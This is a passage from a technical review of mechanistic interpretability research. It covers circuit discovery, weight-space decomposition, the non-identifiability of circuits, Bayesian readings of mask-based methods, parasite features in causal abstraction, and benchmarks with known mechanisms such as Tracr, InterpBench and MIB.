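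After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and fitted new importances for this prompt alone. With random and adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained. The two strongest routes through them are easy to interpret. One carries the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other detects the verb and promotes pronouns. When the researchers used the importances as masks, without random or adversarial variation, only six subcomponents remained, almost all on the same two routes.

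| Circuit | Probability of "her" with $g$ as the mask | Probability of "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small circuit is misleading because it leaves out whatever suppresses other answers, and they suspect that most circuits found with learned masks have the same problem. But the two circuits are suited to different questions. The six subcomponents are enough when everything else is absent, which is what the usual measure of faithfulness tests, while the 150 are closer to what has to stay in place as everything else varies.

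In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what a network uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest of each weight matrix as a single part. In a 12-layer model, they found 248 subcomponents involved in completing "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Swapping the output directions within two pairs of these subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimised for such swaps, so their success is better evidence for the mechanism than accurate reconstruction is. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method may lose some mechanisms when several have the same function.

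It is uncertain whether VPD will work on much larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they tie each part to a feature in the activations. They tested both methods on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B by asking a judge model to pick the one text in five that didn't belong. The judge succeeded 62% of the time for their parts and 20% of the time, no better than chance, for VPD's. But their method drops VPD's requirement that inactive parts be removable in any combination, so its parts may be clearer without describing the mechanism more accurately.

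### How far the Bayesian reading goes

The description-length penalty can be read as a Bayesian prior in which a hypothesis that takes $L$ bits to encode has probability $2^{-L}$. In the example with 18 bits per active part, each additional part divides the prior probability by $2^{18}$, or 262,144. Minimising the sum of this penalty and a reconstruction loss gives the most probable set of active parts under a generalised posterior, but it does not give probabilities for the alternatives.

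This prior also covers only which parts in a fixed list are active. A prior over the decomposition itself would correspond to the description length of that list, which the formula omits. When Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar formula to group subcomponents, they leave this term out because it becomes negligible over a large dataset. The losses that SPD and VPD minimise are further approximations, with coefficients that the researchers tune.

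The random masks have no such interpretation. The draws $r_c$ are test conditions that the method imposes, and they don't represent beliefs about which subcomponents matter. Nor is $g$ a probability. Suppose the network is a single subcomponent with a weight of 1, the loss is $(1-m)^2$, and the penalty is $\lambda g$. Averaged over the random masks, the objective is

$$\frac{(1-g)^2}{3} + \lambda g$$

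and its minimum is at $g = 1 - 1.5\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 2/3. The importance is 0.7 if $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.4 if $\lambda = 0.4$. The subcomponent certainly belongs to the mechanism, because there is nothing else in the network. Its importance falls only because a higher penalty makes it worth accepting more error.

Suppose subcomponents A and B are interchangeable, and a behaviour works whenever their strengths add up to at least 1. Importances of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy this condition, and so do 1 and 0. With $p = 2$, the penalty is lower for the equal values (0.5 against 1), but with $p = 0.4$ it is lower for the unequal ones (1 against 1.52). VPD lowers $p$ from 2 to 0.4 during training, so it would tend to end with one subcomponent at 1 and the other at 0, whereas a posterior with a symmetric prior would give both the same inclusion probability.

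### What a posterior would need

A Bayesian version would first need a variable for whether each subcomponent belongs to the circuit. Let $s_c$ be 1 with probability $\pi_c$ and 0 otherwise, and let the mask be

$$m_c = s_c + (1-s_c)\,r_c .$$

With $\pi_c = 0.3$, the average mask is 0.65, the same as in SPD with $g_c = 0.3$. But the mask is exactly 1 in 30% of draws and below 0.3 in another 21%, while in SPD it is never below 0.3. $\pi_c$ is the probability that the subcomponent is included, and the random strength tests what happens when it is not.

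If $S$ is the set of included subcomponents, a generalised posterior for one behaviour could then be

$$P_\beta(S) \propto 2^{-b|S|}\,\exp\!\big(-\beta L(S)\big)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of subcomponents in $S$, $b$ is the cost of each in bits, and $L(S)$ is the average loss when the subcomponents in $S$ stay intact and the others vary. The researcher would have to justify both $b$ and $\beta$. VPD marks about 2.1% of the subcomponents in use as important at each position. A prior inclusion probability of 2.1% corresponds to $b \approx 5.6$, but VPD's own penalties influenced that percentage, so it isn't independent support for the prior.

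The method would also have to sample sets of subcomponents, or restore the entropy term that trained masks leave out, instead of searching for the best set. It could not enumerate every set, because even the 150 subcomponents for "her" have about $10^{45}$ subsets.

As with sparse features, these probabilities would hold only for the chosen decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions. If so, a posterior over decompositions would not concentrate on one of them, even with unlimited data.

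## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Even when everyone agrees on the units, whether heads, neurons or parts of the weights, several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. A mechanism is identifiable if the available evidence can single it out among the explanations under consideration. There are four ways this can fail:

- One network contains redundant circuits, and any of them is enough for the behaviour.
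- The network processes different inputs with different circuits.
- One algorithm fits in several places in the network.
- Several algorithms fit the same place.

Redundant circuits all exist in the network, so a complete description would include every one of them. Two algorithms proposed for the same neurons, however, are competing explanations, and a researcher needs evidence to choose between them.

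### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph of this MLP as a separate network and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly.

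They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the number of its two inputs that are 1. If any activation above 0 counts as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts as "on", it computes AND. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting from an algorithm didn't give a unique answer either. XOR is equivalent to both "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The researchers tested both algorithms with interchange interventions, which patch an activation in the network and make the matching change in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Each algorithm reached 100% IIA in several places, with 159 such placements in total.

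As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly, because a perfect circuit may contain unnecessary parts. But more than one explanation remained even when the sparsest circuits were preferred. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more gates at once, up to about four, so spare capacity seems to account for some of the extra explanations. Language models have far more capacity than these networks but also far more to compute, so we can't tell from these counts how many explanations to expect there.

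### Circuits trained to avoid each other

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for redundant circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the mask-training method that requires a circuit to work with everything else set to zero. After finding one circuit for identifying indirect objects, they trained another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, which is a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmarks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

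Twenty indirect-object circuits trained in this way had 11 edges in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But each circuit contains about 3% of the network's edges, so 20 unrelated circuits would almost certainly share none. A circuit made of just the 11 shared edges was over 90% accurate, and one made of just three of them reached 86.7%.

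Those three edges form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. When the researchers prohibited all three, DiscoGP no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they also split the prompts by the order of the names, it found good circuits for each order. A circuit for one order can therefore work without these edges, but a circuit for both seems to need at least part of the chain.

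The amount of overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starts with two training losses:

| Task | What the loss rewards | Lowest Jaccard index between two circuits | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | The right answer | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Indirect objects | The full network's output distribution | 0.34 | 97.0% |
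| Python documentation | The right answer | 0.11 | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | The full network's output distribution | 0.34 | 88.3% |

Matching the whole distribution is a stricter requirement than getting the right answer, so fewer alternative circuits can meet it. When only the right answer counts, mask training may also assemble a solution that the network doesn't normally use, as it did in the random speech networks of Wei and colleagues. Some of the circuits that barely overlap could be such solutions.

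Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 edges out of 100. If every choice gives a total between −10 and 10, some interval of width 0.001 must contain more than 800 million of these totals. Very different sets of edges can therefore produce almost the same logit difference. However, the effects of edges add up only approximately, and the argument doesn't establish that the network relies on each of these sets.

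### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. The task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control with natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

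The circuits had different edges in different bands and were larger for rarer words, but the researchers conclude that ACDC had picked different members of a family of interchangeable subgraphs rather than specialised circuits. Edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands.

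A control experiment makes this negative result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. The same tests detected the difference in these six models. In the Pythia models, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points.

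*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports the reverse case, where circuits overlap substantially but don't work in each other's place. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. In GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges for each variant. Then they tested whether the circuit for one variant was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit.

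| Result for a pair of variants | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03. One circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. These failures suggest that the network treats some variants differently. However, the researchers accounted for chance variation in the test prompts but not in circuit discovery, so some failures may come from EAP-IG missing an edge.

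How similar two circuits appear also depends on whether we compare their components or their edges. If one circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D, and another of A→D and B→C, they share all their components but none of their edges. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in formal proofs, one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The two versions' groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than at random, while their sets of the ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal.

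But much of the overlap between the two networks' top ten heads came from how the software broke ties. When many heads have equal scores, a fixed tie-breaking rule can select the same ones in both networks for no meaningful reason. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Evaluating components instead of edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares tests that keep only the selected edges with tests that keep every outgoing edge of any component with a selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

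Much of the disagreement between these studies is therefore about what counts as a different mechanism. Chen and colleagues and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* both find that very different sets of edges can support one behaviour. Chen and colleagues treat these sets as competing mechanisms, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats them as one mechanism because their edges and activations are interchangeable. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their circuits compute the same intermediate values, so their results are compatible with either view. The transfer failures between task variants are a separate finding. Changing a word's frequency doesn't change the required computation, but adding a person or moving the relevant item might.

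### Causal abstraction without limits

Interchange interventions are part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network. Each variable in the algorithm needs a counterpart in the network's activations, and changing either one must have the same effect on the output. A variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They usually train a rotation, which is a linear map, to give a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

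Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five premises:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
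4. The steps of the algorithm can follow the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The second premise means that each activation vector identifies its input, so a complex enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from it. The third means that the map can translate an intervention into an activation vector that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

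In practice, even the fifth premise was unnecessary. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that identifies indirect objects using one variable, the order of the names. With non-linear maps, it reached an IIA of almost 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model. The non-linear maps also worked on test sentences that weren't in the training data, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that such maps can be learned from limited data.

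Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they encode some of it nonlinearly. Other possible restrictions come from earlier debates about probes (small models trained to read information from activations), such as penalising complex maps or controlling for how much a map can memorise. In Bayesian terms, a penalty on complexity is a prior over maps. Without it, every algorithm has some map that predicts the interventions perfectly, so the evidence can't distinguish between them.

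### Parasite features

Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule in which a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule, but a model may have one direction that encodes gender and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose a sentence about a man has activations (−2, −1) and a sentence about a woman has (2, −1), where the first number is the value along the gender direction and the second is the value along the verb direction. The second number is −1 in both because both subjects are singular, and the verb becomes plural when it is above 0. Patching only the component along the diagonal between the two directions, using its value from the woman's sentence, moves the man's sentence by 2 in each direction, to (0,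 1), and the verb becomes plural. The intervention succeeds as if the model followed the rule, although gender has no influence on the verb in normal use. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

They prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature if the two directions exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters. With maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a parasite feature for the absurd rule in Pythia-1B and another for carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B. The second is more worrying because an existing benchmark had proposed the carry as a plausible variable in two-digit addition. Intervening on the carry feature could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing both of its dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random dimensions. This is strong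 evidence that the model doesn't use the feature, but not proof, because other components may have compensated for the loss.

Sutter and colleagues note that an alignment can be unique and still be parasitic. Identifiability ensures that only one candidate passes the tests, but the tests themselves may be poor.

### Bayes factors equal to 1

For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

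$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor. If each result has the same probability under both hypotheses, this factor is 1 for each experiment and $1^n = 1$ for $n$ independent experiments. The odds therefore stay at their prior value, as in the earlier example with two heads.

Activation patching can distinguish the two XOR algorithms even though they give the same output for every input. For example, one neuron might compute "A or B" under the first algorithm and "B and not A" under the second. If we patch that neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the first algorithm predicts an output of 1, because "A or B" becomes true and "not (A and B)" already is. The second predicts 0, because "B and not A" is false for both inputs. If 5% of such tests give the wrong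 output for unrelated reasons, an output of 1 gives a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of the first algorithm.

The 159 placements that Méloux and colleagues found had already passed all their interchange interventions, so more of the same tests would not separate them. The posterior then depends on how the researcher assigns the prior. Suppose 120 of the placements belonged to one algorithm and 39 to the other. If every placement has the same prior probability, the first algorithm gets a posterior probability of 75%. If the researcher instead gives each algorithm half of the prior and divides that half among its placements, each algorithm gets 50%.

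With redundant circuits, a posterior can have several peaks, like those at AC and BC in the earlier three-component network, but the prior can easily make one of them too small to notice. The two circuits of Chen and colleagues have the same accuracy, so a generalised posterior based on accuracy gives a Bayes factor of 1 at any $\beta$. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.01, each extra edge makes a circuit's prior probability 99 times smaller. The smaller circuit has 131 fewer edges, so its posterior odds against the larger one would be about $10^{261}$ to 1, entirely because of the prior.

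### Mixtures of mechanisms

When different inputs use different circuits, a posterior over single circuits is misleading. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* mixes two tasks in one dataset, addition and recalling which item is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for either task alone was nearly useless for the other, with faithfulness of 0.12 and −0.17. One circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall, and 98% of its edges were also in at least one of the single-task circuits. A posterior based on average loss would likewise favour masks that contain both circuits, but would not show that they do separate jobs.

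A mixture model allows for several mechanisms. Let $e_x$ be the results of experiments on prompt $x$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of prompts that use circuit $C_k$. The probability that this prompt uses circuit $k$ is

$$P(k \mid e_x) = \frac{\pi_k\,P(e_x \mid C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(e_x \mid C_j)}$$

Suppose 70% of prompts use one circuit and 30% use another. Ablating a certain head breaks the behaviour on 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the ablation breaks the behaviour on a new prompt, the probability that the prompt uses the first circuit rises from 0.7 to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06) = 0.91. By contrast, a rule like Li and Subramani's, which keeps only components found in at least half of the single-prompt circuits, could miss the second circuit.

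Existing methods assign prompts to groups without such probabilities. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes clustering prompts by their edge scores and finding one circuit per cluster. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) assigns inputs to algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and to evaluate Boolean expressions, and tested algorithms that differ in which intermediate value they compute. A greedy procedure gives each algorithm the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a required IIA, and leaves the remaining inputs unexplained.

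For the Boolean task, one pair of algorithms covered 88% of the 64 inputs at an IIA of 100%, while either algorithm alone covered less than half. Adding a second algorithm should improve coverage somewhat, because it gives the procedure another chance to explain each input. Pîslar and colleagues choose the groups using the same interventions that measure IIA, so the result doesn't show that the groups would predict the effects of new interventions. A Bayesian mixture could include a prior against extra mechanisms, and researchers could test its assignments with new interventions. It would still assume that each input uses one mechanism, which is wrong for redundant circuits that are active together.

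### The cost of exact inference

Computing a posterior over circuits exactly is at least as hard as counting the circuits that reproduce the network's output. Suppose the prior over masks is uniform, and the likelihood is 1 for masks that reproduce the output and 0 for the rest. If $N$ masks reproduce it, each has a posterior probability of $1/N$, so computing the posterior exactly also gives $N$.

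Adolfi and colleagues determined the difficulty of several such problems for MLPs:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that works on one given input | NP-complete |
| Find a circuit of limited size that works on all inputs | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, thought to be harder still |
| Count the circuits that work on one given input | #P-complete |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps with every working circuit | NP-hard |
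| Find a working circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time |

The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP problems, and its hardest problems are at least as hard as any in NP. An efficient algorithm for exact posteriors in all MLPs would therefore imply that P = NP. Finding the most probable mask is no easier in general. If the prior favours small circuits strongly enough, the most probable mask is the smallest one that works, and even approximating its size is hard.

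The last problem in the table is easy because it requires only a working circuit with at least one neuron that the circuit needs. If ablating every neuron changes the output, a researcher can ablate neurons one at a time until the output first changes. The neurons that were intact just before that step form a working circuit, and the last neuron ablated is one that it needs. The other neurons in it may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often finds useful circuits because it is well suited to this easier problem.

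Approximate inference may still work well on a particular trained network, but it can't be guaranteed to find every peak of the posterior in every network. To sample fairly from all working circuits up to a given size in any MLP, a sampler would have to find such a circuit whenever one exists, which is NP-hard.

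## Testing inferred circuits against known mechanisms

Approximate inference has no general guarantee of correctness, so researchers have to test it on networks whose mechanism they already know. High accuracy can't replace this test, because researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which of several accurate circuits a network normally uses.

### Compiled programs and trained copies

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to build the network to implement it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, which has two main kinds of operation. The compiler implements operations that change the value at each position separately as MLPs, and operations that select certain positions and average their values as attention heads. It works out which values each variable can take, builds a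 block of weights for every operation, and places each block after the ones it depends on.

One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. On "xacx", the output at the last token is 0.5. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages.

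The mechanism of a Tracr-compiled transformer is known with certainty, but the network looks little like a trained one. Every variable has its own dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. Most weights are zero, and there is no layer normalisation. The weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train a model to translate them back into programs. Over 30% of the programs it produced matched the originals exactly, and over 70% did the same thing.

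Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the known circuit but obtain the weights by training. They assign each part of a program to a particular head or MLP in a new network, then train the network with three losses:

1. The network has to give the right answer.
2. If the researchers patch a circuit component with its value from another input, the output has to change as the program's output would after the same swap.
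3. If they patch a component outside the circuit, the answer has to stay the same.

The paper adds the third loss to an earlier method. Without it, components outside the circuit still influenced the output, even though the network passed the other two tests. Training continued until the network passed both kinds of patching test on every validation example. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

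The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, but their mechanism is certain only for some interventions. When the researchers replaced components' outputs with averages, only components in the circuit mattered. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuit mattered too. The third loss makes an outside component irrelevant to differences between inputs, but the network may still rely on that component's constant output.

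### Mechanisms that researchers infer afterwards

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to interpret by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They trained the models on Python code, and in the sparsest ones about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss on each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

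The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' nodes severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reported that many individual weights in weight-sparse models can also be interpreted, far more than in ordinary models.

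Nobody built these mechanisms into the models, so the researchers' descriptions could be wrong. The best evidence that they are right is a successful prediction. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a bracket signal over all preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication of work by Gao and colleagues, questions their pruning method but not their sparse training. Its author trained masks for a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, although the model had presumably never learned such a rule. The author also pruned the model using prompts that always mentioned two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun referred to the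 first. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that were almost always wrong. A circuit would make this error if it chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The replication replaced outputs with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which the replication's author thinks might have given more faithful circuits.

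Hand-derived circuits in ordinary networks have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to compiled programs:

| Source | Origin of the mechanism | Certainty | Resemblance to an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | A person writes it | Complete | Low |
| InterpBench | A person chooses it and training enforces it | High, for patching between inputs | Similar weights, but small and limited to one task |
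| Weight-sparse models | Training produces it and researchers infer it | Moderate | Learns from real code, but with unusual weights and 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Hand-derived circuits | Training produces it and researchers infer it | Low | Complete |

Researchers have often treated the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects as the correct answer when testing other methods, although it failed all three of the strict tests by Shi and colleagues. This use is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching, so the comparison favors methods that resemble patching and penalizes a method for correctly identifying a head missing from their list.

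The choice of known circuits can change which method appears better. On hand-derived circuits, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$). EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain attribution patching did poorly. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until they passed every test. This may favour ACDC, which doesn't use gradients.

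### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four language models with 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and a science exam. The researchers also trained a fifth model, in the InterpBench style, that has a known circuit for identifying indirect objects.

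The first track tests methods for finding circuits. A method ranks the edges, and the benchmark keeps a fraction $k$ of them, from 0.1% upwards, while patching the rest with values from another prompt. With $m$ as the logit difference, $N$ as the full network and $\varnothing$ as the network with everything patched, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

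Plotting $f$ against $k$ gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR increases with a circuit's performance, while CMD measures the circuit's distance from the full network, so a CMD of 0 is best. If $f$ were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. If $f$ were 0.5 at every size, both would be 0.5. CMD is the better guide to the network's own mechanism because CPR is higher for circuits that outperform the network.

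For the known circuit, MIB reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. These were some of the scores at release:

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen2.5, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
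| Patching each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with averaging over inputs was the best method overall on the language models. However, small differences in CMD mean little. A method would score about 0.02 if its circuits were useless with up to 2% of the model's edges and perfect with more. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges hardly affect the score, although people have the best chance of understanding them.

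*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The bootstrap filter of Nikankin and colleagues, combined with other changes to edge selection, had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 for Qwen2.5 on indirect objects. But the combination scored 0.45 for Llama 3.1 on multiple choice, where EAP-IG scored 0.14 or better.

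The highest CPR came from Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, whose paper is also called *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They averaged the edge scores of three attribution methods and a hard concrete mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Their average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG, but both had an average CMD of 0.03. Their circuits therefore favoured the right answer more strongly than EAP-IG's but didn't match the network more closely.

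None of the competition's new methods has a score for the known circuit. The leaderboard remains open, and Arora and colleagues have since tested relevance patching on Llama 3.1. They note that MIB's graphs use whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser than the neurons they use.

The second track tests how well methods locate where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. The best method at release learned a rotation of the activations for each variable. SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. On the easier science questions, the average scores for answer position in Gemma 2 were 76% for the rotation, 63% for ordinary dimensions and 54% for SAE features.

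In the competition, nonlinear transformations raised some scores further. Arad and colleagues warn that such transformations may compute a variable the model doesn't use, as with Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps. The competition track has no known mechanism to check against. One of its variables is the carry in two-digit addition, for which Sutter and colleagues found a parasite feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

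Both tracks test whether a method can locate a computation, but they don't test whether an explanation of it is correct. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench networks to test explanations written by AI agents.

### SAE features that never activate

Researchers can also use known mechanisms to test whether an SAE feature does what its direction suggests. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and the network represented only 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations and counted a true feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that of some SAE feature. To test for a causal effect, Bal activated each true feature alone and ablated its SAE match.

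The paper's abstract gives a striking figure, that up to 77% of recovered features in a poor SAE had no causal effect. The figure comes from 17 of 22 matches, but SAEs with those settings recovered only 11% of the features on average, so most of the 17 can't have met the standard for recovery. Bal identifies one that did, with a similarity of 0.92. A more carefully controlled rerun gave lower rates:

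| SAE | Features recovered | Recovered but never active |
|---|---|---|
| Good (4 features active per input) | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor (13 active per input) | 18 of 22 | 3 |

All five failures had the same cause. The toy network stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for both. Because SAE activations can't be negative, that SAE feature responded to only one of the two, even though it matched the other almost perfectly apart from the sign. Checking the sign would have excluded these five cases without any intervention.

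Forcing the SAE feature to a negative value did produce the missing feature in the output, and it affected that feature at least 143 times as much as it affected the average other feature. The SAE feature's direction was therefore right, but a circuit search that relies on ablation would leave the SAE feature out.

Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with a lower standard of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the match for one of them never activated. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 58%, so this result shows that the problem occurs in a real model but not how common it is.

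Transcoders can misdescribe a whole mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy network for Boolean logic, a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects. The output is still correct, so researchers can detect the error only by comparing the inferred circuit with the known mechanism.

### Calibration and the Brier score

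Most of these comparisons evaluate rankings. AUROC depends only on the order of the edges. Precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's edges that the method selects) also depend only on this order if the researcher fixes how many edges to select. Squaring every probability would change 0.8 to 0.64 but leave all three scores the same.

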